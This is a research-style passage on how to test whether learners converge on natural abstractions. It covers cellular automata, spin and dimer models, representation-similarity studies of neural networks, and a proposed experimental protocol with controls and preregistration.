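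The dimer model is a harder test of the method. A dimer is a small rod that covers two neighbouring sites of a grid, and every site must belong to exactly one dimer. *Emergence* (2025), a review, reports that Gökmen and colleagues consider this model a "stringent test" because the important large-scale variables are so different from the dimers. These variables include vortices in a "height field", a surface constructed from the arrangement of the dimers.

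The surface is constructed by colouring the sites like a chessboard and giving each square between four sites a height. Going anticlockwise around a black site or clockwise around a white one, the height rises by 1 across an edge with no dimer and falls by 3 across an edge with one. Each site has exactly one dimer, so a full circuit gives 1 + 1 + 1 − 3 = 0, and the heights are consistent. The code contains only dimers and the rule that they can't overlap or leave gaps.

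*Statistical physics through the lens of real-space mutual information* (Gökmen, Ringel and colleagues, 2021) developed the method further and tested it on the dimer model. A search that finds variables based on the surface can't just be returning the program's own variables. But physicists had known about the surface for decades, so the builders could have written down the target in advance.

### What the builder still chooses

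The builder still chooses the grid, the interactions between neighbours and the update rule. An elementary automaton limits what the builder can put in through these choices, because its rule contains only eight bits, too few to encode a list of colours, shapes and positions. But a builder can pick one of the 256 rules because its behaviour can be summarised in a particular way, as someone who wanted traffic jams might pick rule 184.

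Larger rules leave more room for the experimenters' choices to affect the result. Israeli and Goldenfeld wanted a rule that was as powerful as rule 110 but had a less trivial coarse-graining, so they used a 14-colour automaton designed by Albert and Culik. The design left some entries of the update table blank, and they filled these with the instruction to copy the cell's present colour. They found many coarse-grainings, and in all of them the coarse rule also copies each cell. Their choice for the blank entries may well have produced this result.

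They also describe a cellular automaton whose cells each contain a letter and a digit. The letters follow rule 110, the digits follow rule 128, and neither affects the other. Ignoring the letters leaves a simple, predictable world. The example proves that such a reduction can exist, as intended, but the digits are effectively a planted factor. So a world can fail to meet the first condition even if it has no variable called "colour" or "shape".

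Locality and uniformity are harder to classify. Israeli and Goldenfeld noticed that the update table for blocks of four cells takes 16,384 bits, although the eight bits of the original rule determine all of it. They conjecture that large-scale rules are easy to simplify because they contain so little information for their size. If they are right, short summaries are common because the same local rule applies everywhere, which the builder chose. A defender of such simulations can reply that physical laws are also local and the same everywhere, as far as anyone can tell. If those two properties generally lead to short summaries, real systems have short summaries for the same reason the simulation does.

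This defence covers the laws but not every detail of the method. A builder can re-encode the state to test whether a summary depends on the original cells, and can replace the simulation with a physical device, but still has to choose what to measure. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026), which discusses the mutual-information method as a possible tool for studying AI systems, describes it as well suited to uniform spatial systems. It also notes that the number of new variables determines how much the method compresses. If a builder allows only one new variable per block, the method will give a one-variable summary whether or not the system has one. Reporting how much information each extra variable adds would show whether there is a natural place to stop adding them.

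### Famous systems and textbook answers

Physicists prefer systems they can understand, and a short summary makes a system easier to understand. Suppose only one system in ten has such a summary, but nearly all the systems in textbooks do. A method tested on textbook systems could then succeed nearly every time, and the tests wouldn't show that most systems lack a short summary. The Ising model is a particularly favourable choice because Lars Onsager solved the two-dimensional version without a magnetic field exactly in 1944, and physicists have studied its large-scale behaviour ever since.

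This selection effect matters most for abstractability and less for convergence. Researchers can test convergence in a world known to have a good summary, but the result then applies only to worlds of that kind.

Human concepts can also re-enter through the way abstractions are scored. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of ten simulated systems, each with a high-level explanation that they call "consensual". They wrote the maps from low-level to high-level variables by hand, then altered one of the two levels to make the explanation false. They tested whether more than thirty metrics could tell the valid explanations from the false ones. The only reliable metrics compared the effects of interventions at the two levels and also intervened on low-level variables that the explanation left out. Their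 own metric, the Causal Abstraction Error, passed every test and could give a stable answer with as few as 30 sampled interventions.

Known answers are useful here because validating a metric requires some cases where the right verdict is clear. But if someone used the same ten systems to test whether a network's concepts are natural, a high score would mean that its concepts matched people's. A network that found a different summary that was just as accurate and short would get a low score.

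A low score against a textbook answer can also mean that the method is poor. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a microprocessor. The researchers could observe everything in it, but the methods failed to recover the high-level organisation that engineers had designed.

Part of the remedy is to apply the Causal Abstraction Error to the network's own summary instead of the textbook's. The metric needs a proposed high-level model and a map from the low-level variables to it, but neither has to come from a person. A builder could score naturalness separately from human use by first testing whether interventions on the network's variables have the predicted effects in the simulation, and only then comparing those variables with human concepts.

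### Rules drawn at random

If the problem is that people pick systems with known summaries, an obvious solution is to pick the rules at random. *CellARC* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning puzzles based on cellular automata, does this. It describes the puzzles as "non-anthropocentric" because their structure comes from formal rules rather than human sketches. The builders still set the number of colours, the size of the neighbourhood, the family of rules and several measures of difficulty, so they affect which patterns are likely even though they don't choose any particular pattern.

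That choice can make a large difference. With blocks of two cells and two coarse colours, Israeli and Goldenfeld could coarse-grain about a third of the elementary rules. A block of two cells has four patterns, so the block version of an elementary rule is itself a four-colour rule. When they instead filled in a four-colour table at random, only about one in 16 million, on average, had a valid coarse-graining. Both procedures choose a rule blindly, but their success rates differ by a factor of about five million.

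Critics of random rules can therefore argue that most such rules have no interesting abstractions. *Prediction* (2010) reports a mathematical result that gives this argument some support. With probability 1, a dynamical system chosen at random from the space of all such systems has no shortcut for predicting its detailed behaviour. But the review also notes that Israeli and Goldenfeld's work shows that a system without such a shortcut may still have a predictable coarse description.

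They also argued that almost every automaton has a coarse-graining at a large enough scale. In numerical tests with 10,000 rules for each setting, the share of rules with at least one missing block pattern approached 100 percent as the blocks grew. But a missing pattern guarantees only a reduction to rule 0. To look for better reductions, they generated rules with limited complexity and allowed only maps that divide the colours into two equal groups. The success rate still approached 100 percent for the simplest rules. The equal split excludes maps that single out one missing colour, but a rule that never produces any colour in one of the groups would still pass.

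Conserved quantities are just as scarce. Only five of the 256 elementary rules conserve the number of black cells. One leaves every cell as it is, two move the whole pattern sideways, and the other two are the traffic rule and its mirror image. A rule drawn at random therefore has less than a 1 percent chance of being one of the two traffic rules.

Rules without high-level summaries don't refute the natural abstraction hypothesis, because it is about physical systems, not every rule one could write down. They are still useful as controls. If networks trained on such a rule appeared to share a rich high-level summary, the experimenter would have reason to doubt the score.

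For the main experiment, a program could generate many rules and keep those with a short, informative and nearly closed summary, without revealing the summaries to the person who trains the networks. That person could then test convergence in worlds whose summaries nobody planted. The experiment would no longer test abstractability, because the program would have discarded the worlds without such summaries. Reporting how many rules passed would partly make up for this, but only for the family of rules the program drew from.

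### Sealed predictions and unknown summaries

Even with a random rule, an experimenter can compare a trained network with many possible summaries and report only the best match, which inflates the chance of success just as reporting the best of 50 training runs does. This is a real danger with automata because a single rule often has several valid coarse-grainings. Israeli and Goldenfeld say the choice of description is partly subjective and partly set by the system, since the rule determines which descriptions work and the investigator picks one.

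The experimenter can avoid this by registering, before training, the summary that the theory predicts, the score, and what would count as a failure. For an automaton, the theory might predict that networks trained to forecast the distant future will represent a certain coarse state, but that networks trained to forecast the next step won't. That is more demanding than predicting recovery alone. Registration doesn't help with the choice of system, though, because a builder can register a prediction about the Ising model's magnetisation and already be almost certain of the answer.

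A system whose summary nobody knows would avoid that objection. The builder doesn't need the answer in advance, because a proposed coarse-graining is much easier to check than to find. With blocks of eight cells and two coarse colours, there are about 10⁷⁷ possible maps, but a computer can check any one of them by trying the 16.8 million patterns of three neighbouring blocks. If a network's internal variables suggested a new map for rule 30, a computer could test it against the commuting condition within seconds, without using any human concepts.

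Rule 30 and the other fifteen unsolved rules may be poor candidates. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that they had failed only for lack of computing power, but nobody has proved that a coarse-graining exists. If every cell starts black or white by an independent coin toss, an onto rule keeps the cells independent and equally likely to be black or white at every later step. Separate regions of the row at any one moment then share no information, so the only natural latent over them is a constant. The theory therefore predicts that a search for any other would fail. Natural latents could still exist between different times or from less random starts.

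Irregular systems may be more promising. *Compression theory for inhomogeneous systems* (2023) extends the information-based approach to systems without a uniform grid, where standard renormalisation methods are harder to apply and fewer answers can be found in textbooks. But the check is less decisive in these systems. In an automaton, an experimenter can determine whether a proposed summary commutes with the rule. In an irregular spin system, they can estimate how much information a variable carries about distant regions, but usually can't prove that no better variable exists. A test that compares learners with one another would not need a target.

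The table compares these designs. "Empty summaries" are those that meet the criterion but reveal almost nothing about the system.

| Design | High-level variable in the code? | Can empty summaries pass? | Does the builder know the answer beforehand? | Do human concepts enter the score? | Main remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes drawn from a list of factors | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Circularity |
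| Gas or bouncing balls, scored on energy | Not for energy | No | Yes | Yes | An unusually favourable system |
| Automata with the commuting condition alone | Usually not | Yes | Sometimes | No | Most successes may be trivial |
| Automata with added limits on size and lost information | Usually not | No, if the limits are strict | Sometimes | No | The builder sets the limits |
| Spin systems compared with renormalisation theory | No | No | Usually | Yes, through a theory that measurements support | Physicists chose systems they understood |
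| Simulations with agreed explanations | Varies | No | Yes | Yes | Rewards agreement with people |
| Random rules with sealed predictions | No | Depends on the criterion | No, if a program finds the target | No | Many rules may have no useful summary |
| Rules with no known summary | No | Depends on the criterion | No | No | There may be nothing to find |

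## Comparing learners with one another instead of with a planted answer

If nobody knows a world's summary, an experimenter can't score a learner against it, but can train several different learners in that world and measure whether they arrive at the same summary. Nobody has to plant a factor or pick a textbook answer, so the circularity argument no longer applies in its original form.

Two learners may agree because the world has a natural summary, or because they have the same camera, architecture or goal. Agreement is evidence of naturalness only if the experimenter can trace it to the world.

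### A game on 36 pixels

In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Alfred Harwood argues that when learners agree, it is almost entirely because they are similar to each other. He illustrates this with a game on the 6 by 6 grid of black and white pixels. An agent sees the whole grid, moves a cursor one square at a time, and can flip the colour of the pixel under it. After a million steps, the agent gets one point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. The grid then resets to a random pattern.

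One perfect strategy lists what to do at each pixel for each colour, which takes 72 cases. Another takes only four, because it treats all pixels in the top half alike, and likewise for the bottom half. Harwood expects training that penalises long programs to produce the second strategy, while a learner without that penalty might learn the first and never form the concept of a half.

He then keeps the limit and changes the goal. A second agent gets points for white pixels on the outer rim and black pixels in the inner 4 by 4 square, so it should form the concepts of rim and centre instead. Each half contains 18 pixels, eight of them in the centre, so knowing which half a pixel is in doesn't help predict whether it is in the centre. The two agents summarise the same world differently, even though they have the same view of it and the same limits.

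Harwood tentatively suggests several ways to save the hypothesis from such examples. Its defenders could claim only that some natural abstractions exist, or that the world has an objective set of abstractions that most learners may not find. They could also define exactly how similar the learners have to be. Or they could require the learners to have similar sensors, environments, constraints and goals, but he thinks this would bring the hypothesis close to a "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis", the claim that identical learners agree.

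In the comments, Wentworth accepted only one of these four requirements, the one about environments. He thinks learners with different sensors can converge, but need more ability to do so. People can't see infrared or radio waves, for example, but came to use both concepts as their abilities grew. He agreed that a failure to converge across different goals and constraints would count against the hypothesis. But he added that the goals and constraints must reward fairly general abilities, and that the learners must acquire them. Narrow agents may each use only some of the natural abstractions.

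He argues that an agent could avoid abstractions by simulating everything in detail, but that this could take exponentially more computing power or data. An agent that used an abstraction that doesn't fit the world would make wrong predictions. He therefore expects reasoning that is both efficient and correct to use natural abstractions.

### Can such a small world reward general ability?

The pixel game can't meet Wentworth's condition as it stands. The long strategy has only 18 times as many cases as the short one, and even a small network could store it, so a learner loses very little by avoiding abstractions. Nothing on the grid changes unless the agent changes it, so the agent has almost nothing to predict. If the reset chooses each pixel's colour by an independent coin toss, no pixel carries information about any other, so the only natural latent over the starting grid is a constant.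 The theory therefore doesn't predict that anyone will form the concept of a half. One commenter similarly pointed out that the halves and the rim are features of the goals, not of the world.

A more general agent wouldn't need concepts like halves or rims either. Suppose that at the start of each game, the agent sees a target pattern picked at random from the 69 billion possible ones. One short program handles every target by flipping the pixels that differ from it.

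The same commenter suggested letting both agents play on one grid, so that each has to learn the other's split to predict its moves. The theory supports this suggestion, because the splits are facts about the world once the world includes players. Suppose an observer sees grids that one of the two agents has finished, but doesn't know which agent. The two goals require the same colour on 18 pixels and opposite colours on the other 18. Any one pixel where the goals differ reveals the player's goal, and the goal determines the rest of the grid. The goal is therefore a natural latent over any two parts of the grid that each contain such a pixel.

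A rule-only world such as the traffic automaton is better for varying the goals. On a long circular road where a fraction ρ of the cells contain cars, the average speed settles at 1 cell per step if ρ is at most one half, and at (1 − ρ)/ρ otherwise. The flow, or the number of cars passing a point per step, is ρ times the speed. A learner trained to predict only the flow can treat densities of 30 and 70 percent alike, because both give a flow of 0.3. A learner trained to predict only the speed must distinguish those two, but can treat 30 and 40 percent alike. A learner trained to predict both needs the density itself, which is the flow divided by the speed.

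Narrow learners can therefore disagree in a world where all sufficiently general learners would agree. But this also lets defenders of the hypothesis excuse any disagreement by saying the learners weren't general enough. Harwood complained in the comments that people kept agreeing with him that many systems don't converge, but didn't treat this as evidence against the hypothesis. The experimenter can rule out this excuse by defining general ability before the test. For example, a learner might qualify only if it can master new goals in the same world from a few examples.

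### Networks that combine shuffles

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) compared small networks by working out how each one solved its task. The task was to combine two operations into one, such as adding hours on a clock or performing one shuffle of five objects after another.

Suppose the clock has 113 hours. The network picks a whole number k and represents each hour a by the angle 2πka/113. To add a and b, it adds their angles and gives every possible answer c the score

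cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

For any k from 1 to 56, the right answer scores highest, at 1, but some wrong answer scores 0.998. The closest wrong answers differ from one k to another, so a network can separate right from wrong more clearly by adding the scores for several values of k. Nothing in the addition table favours one value over another, so we should expect networks from different training runs to use different ones.

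For other operations, Chughtai and colleagues replace the angles with matrices. A representation is a way of turning operations into matrices, and each set of operations has a fixed list of basic representations. For shuffles of five objects, six of these are useful. In their account, the network multiplies the matrices for the two shuffles and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer.

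Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven sets of operations, with two architectures and four runs each, and concluded that all the networks used this method. But the runs differed in which representations they used and how many. In 50 runs on shuffles of five objects, networks most often used two representations, typically the four-dimensional "standard" representation and the "sign" representation, which records whether a shuffle takes an odd or even number of swaps. Three others appeared less often, and the six-dimensional one never did. The researchers call this evidence for weak universality, in which networks share a family of solutions, and against strong universality, in which they all find the same one.

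This fits Wentworth's view that learners use subsets of a discrete set of abstractions. But two learners can use subsets of the same list and still have little in common. If two networks each picked two of the six representations at random, they would share none 40 percent of the time. The networks agreed more than that, repeatedly choosing sign and standard, but the world may not be the reason. They preferred standard to another four-dimensional representation that performs better for the same total size of weights, which suggests that something about training influenced the choice.

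The differences between runs are also weak evidence against natural latents. If the two shuffles are drawn independently and at random, any two of the three shuffles (the first, the second and the result) are independent. The only natural latent over the three is a constant, so the theory doesn't predict which representation a network will use.

### Two readings of the same networks

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the setup for shuffles and reached a different conclusion. They trained 128 networks on shuffles of five objects and 100 on shuffles of six. In their account, each neuron checks whether the result belongs to a certain set of shuffles, such as all those that move object 1 to place 5, and the networks don't multiply matrices.

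Such a neuron can do this with simple arithmetic. The first shuffle moves object 1 to some place m, and the second moves whatever is at some place n to place 5. The combined shuffle therefore moves object 1 to place 5 exactly when m = n. If the neuron assigns a different number to each place and subtracts the number for n from the number for m, it gets zero exactly when m = n. Twenty-five checks of this kind, one for each pairing of an object with a place, are enough to identify any shuffle of five objects.

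The two accounts can predict the same outputs, so an experimenter who looked only at outputs would find support for both. A network that counts how many objects a candidate answer puts in the right place scores the correct answer 5 and any wrong answer at most 3. Comparing matrices in the standard representation always gives this count minus one.

Stander and colleagues tested the two accounts by intervening on the networks. In their account, all that matters about a neuron's input is whether it is zero, so replacing the usual activation function, which turns negative inputs into zero, with the absolute value should do no harm. When they did this, accuracy stayed at 100 percent and the error fell. Reversing the sign of one shuffle's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, but reversing both left it at 100 percent, as their account predicts. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication except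 in the sign representation, where it amounts to multiplying 1s and −1s. These results favour their account over the earlier one.

The dispute matters for any comparison between learners because which networks count as alike can depend on which account is used. Stander and colleagues describe neurons in different runs that check the same kind of set, but under the matrix account these neurons would belong to different circuits. So even without a planted answer, counting how often two networks share a mechanism depends on a human description of that mechanism. It is safer to compare the networks' internal variables directly, for example by predicting one network's variables from the other's.

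### Large models and similarity by chance

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made such a comparison with large models in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They gave pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, then checked whether pictures that were close together in the vision model had captions that were close together in the language model. They report that larger vision and language models agree more about which items are similar, and they suggest that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

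In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the test with 1,024 captioned images and 204 pairs of models. They found two ways larger models get higher scores without agreeing more.

The first is width, the number of internal variables in a layer. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities among items in one model with those in the other. If two models have unrelated random values for d variables on n items, their expected CKA is about d/(n + d). The ratio of d to n in the test ranged from 0.19 to 8, so pure noise would score from 0.16 to 0.89. Real models have correlated variables, which reduces the effect. A measure based on each item's ten nearest neighbours avoids the problem, since random models share about 1 percent of neighbours at any width.

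The second is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a high score, and two 48-layer models give 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling which caption belonged to which picture and recalculating the best match. They repeated this many times to find a threshold that shuffled pairs exceed only 5 percent of the time. They then rescaled the scores so that the threshold became 0 and a perfect score stayed at 1. If the threshold is 0.80, for example, a raw score of 0.85 becomes 0.25.

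After the correction, the correlation between CKA and the language models' performance fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA did not increase systematically with model size. The correlation between shared nearest neighbours and performance stayed near 0.85. The researchers conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart the items are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast doesn't by itself show that only small-scale structure converges.

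Disagreement about distances doesn't rule out a natural abstraction. If one network stores a temperature and another stores its logarithm, they have the same information and will mostly agree about close neighbours, but not about distances. Agreement on neighbours is evidence that the networks have something in common, but it doesn't identify the shared variable or show that it comes from the world. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers don't yet agree on what models are converging towards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) accepts that models may come to share a statistical model of whatever generates their observations, but objects to inferring a single underlying reality from this.

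### Models of molecules and materials

Captions and photographs both come from people, so they may share human concepts. Scientific data partly avoid this problem. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some receive the three-dimensional positions of atoms, while others receive a line of text that encodes the atoms and their bonds.

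On a neighbour-based measure, the two kinds of model agreed more on small molecules than the best-matched vision and language models had agreed with each other. Models of materials also became more similar to the best model as their energy predictions improved. The estimated number of dimensions needed to describe a model's representations was similar across models, about 5 for a set of small molecules and about 10 for a more varied set of materials.

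The agreement between models that take text and models that take atomic positions is the best evidence here, because their inputs describe matter in very different ways. The trend among models of materials is harder to interpret. Many of them trained on the same large dataset as the best model, so they may resemble it partly because they learned from the same examples. Most models that take atomic positions also learned from energies that researchers had calculated with density functional theory, an approximate method, so they may have converged on features of the approximation as well as features of matter.

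Edamadaka and colleagues found direct evidence that training data matter. On materials similar to the training examples, models with different architectures but the same data were more alike than models with the same architecture but different data. On unfamiliar molecules, models with the same architecture were more alike instead. Nearly all the models performed poorly on these molecules and represented much the same incomplete information, so high agreement can mean that learners are missing the same things.

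The model MACE-OFF predicted the energies of small molecules well but didn't resemble the other good models. Edamadaka and colleagues interpret this as a sign that its solution doesn't generalise, and point out that one of the better-aligned models beats it on a broader benchmark. That independent comparison is essential because if researchers took poor alignment itself as proof that a model was bad, no good model could count as evidence against convergence.

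### Separating the world from the learners

The obvious objection to all this evidence is that the learners agree because they share data and design. Even very different neural networks, for example, are trained by small adjustments to their weights and tend to find smooth solutions.

*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) shows how much a learner's design can matter, even in simulated worlds. Its models learned to predict five simulated control tasks using different fixed image encoders. Models with transformer encoders became more alike during training, but one with a ResNet encoder, an older design, diverged from them. A simple translation between the models' internal variables recovered planning performance, so the similarity was useful for planning. But the result is more naturally read as convergence within a type of architecture than across learners in general.

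An experimenter can estimate the effect of design by training the same architecture in different worlds and showing the networks the same test images. Suppose the corrected similarity scores are as follows.

| | Same architecture | Different architectures |
|---|---|---|
| Same world | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Different worlds | 0.40 | 0.05 |

These numbers are invented. An experimenter who compared only networks of one architecture in one world would report 0.60, but networks of that architecture score 0.40 even when they have learned from different worlds. The score of 0.45 is better evidence of naturalness, because it comes from networks with different architectures, and such networks score only 0.05 when they have learned from different worlds.

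The same reasoning applies to learners with different goals, memory limits or sensors. Comparing learners with different sensors requires an extra check, because the comparison is fair only for information that both sensors transmit.

Two untrained networks that receive the same images will often score above a baseline made by shuffling the test items, because even such networks tend to respond alike to nearly identical images. The experimenter should therefore also measure how similar untrained networks are and count only the similarity that training adds.

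### A protocol

The following design combines these controls. The numbers are suggestions.

1. Have a program generate 20 rule-only worlds that are too large to memorise and that have short, informative summaries. Keep the summaries hidden from the people who train and compare the networks. Add 20 control worlds in which a search has found no such summary.
2. Before training, register the similarity measure, the baselines, the definition of general ability, and the scores that would count as success and failure.
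3. In each world, train networks with every combination of three architectures, two sensors, four sets of goals and three memory limits, with five random seeds each. This gives 360 networks per world and 10,800 pairs that differ in all four respects. Include narrow and broad sets of goals. One architecture should make no assumption about which inputs are neighbours.
4. Test each network on new starting states and new goals to see whether it meets the definition of general ability. Train a separate model with the correct answers supplied to check that both sensors transmit the information needed for the hidden summary. Someone outside the comparison team should do this.
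5. Show each pair of networks the same states through their own sensors. Use half the states to fit a simple map from each network's internal variables to the other's, and score the maps on the other half. Require success in both directions, because a network that stores the entire state can predict any other network's summary.
6. Compare the scores with those of shuffled states, untrained networks, networks of the same design from other worlds, and networks trained in the control worlds. If the score is the best of several layers, choose the best layer in the baselines too.
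7. Replace one network's summary with a translated version of another's and check whether the first can still do its task. Then change the summary and check whether the network's behaviour changes as expected.
8. Reveal the hidden summaries. Test whether what the networks share satisfies mediation and redundancy in the simulation, and only then ask whether people have a word for it.

The result would support naturalness if general learners that differ in all four respects agreed well above every baseline, if their agreement increased as their goals broadened, and if the summary they shared were a natural latent of the world. Harwood credits Alex Altair with the related suggestion that small differences in goals should change a learner's abstractions only slightly, and that large changes in the abstractions should require extremely different goals. The experimenter can test this by changing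 the goals in steps.

It would count against naturalness if learners that passed the tests of general ability still formed different summaries in worlds where both sensors could detect a natural latent. It would also count against naturalness if agreement depended mainly on architecture, or if broader goals did not make learners more alike. If the networks agreed just as much in the control worlds, the experimenter should first suspect that the measure was flawed or that the search had missed a summary.

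Neither disagreement between narrow learners nor a network's failure to learn its task would settle the question. If most networks failed the test of general ability, the experimenter would need larger networks or richer worlds before drawing a conclusion. Redefining general ability after seeing which networks agreed would make the test worthless.
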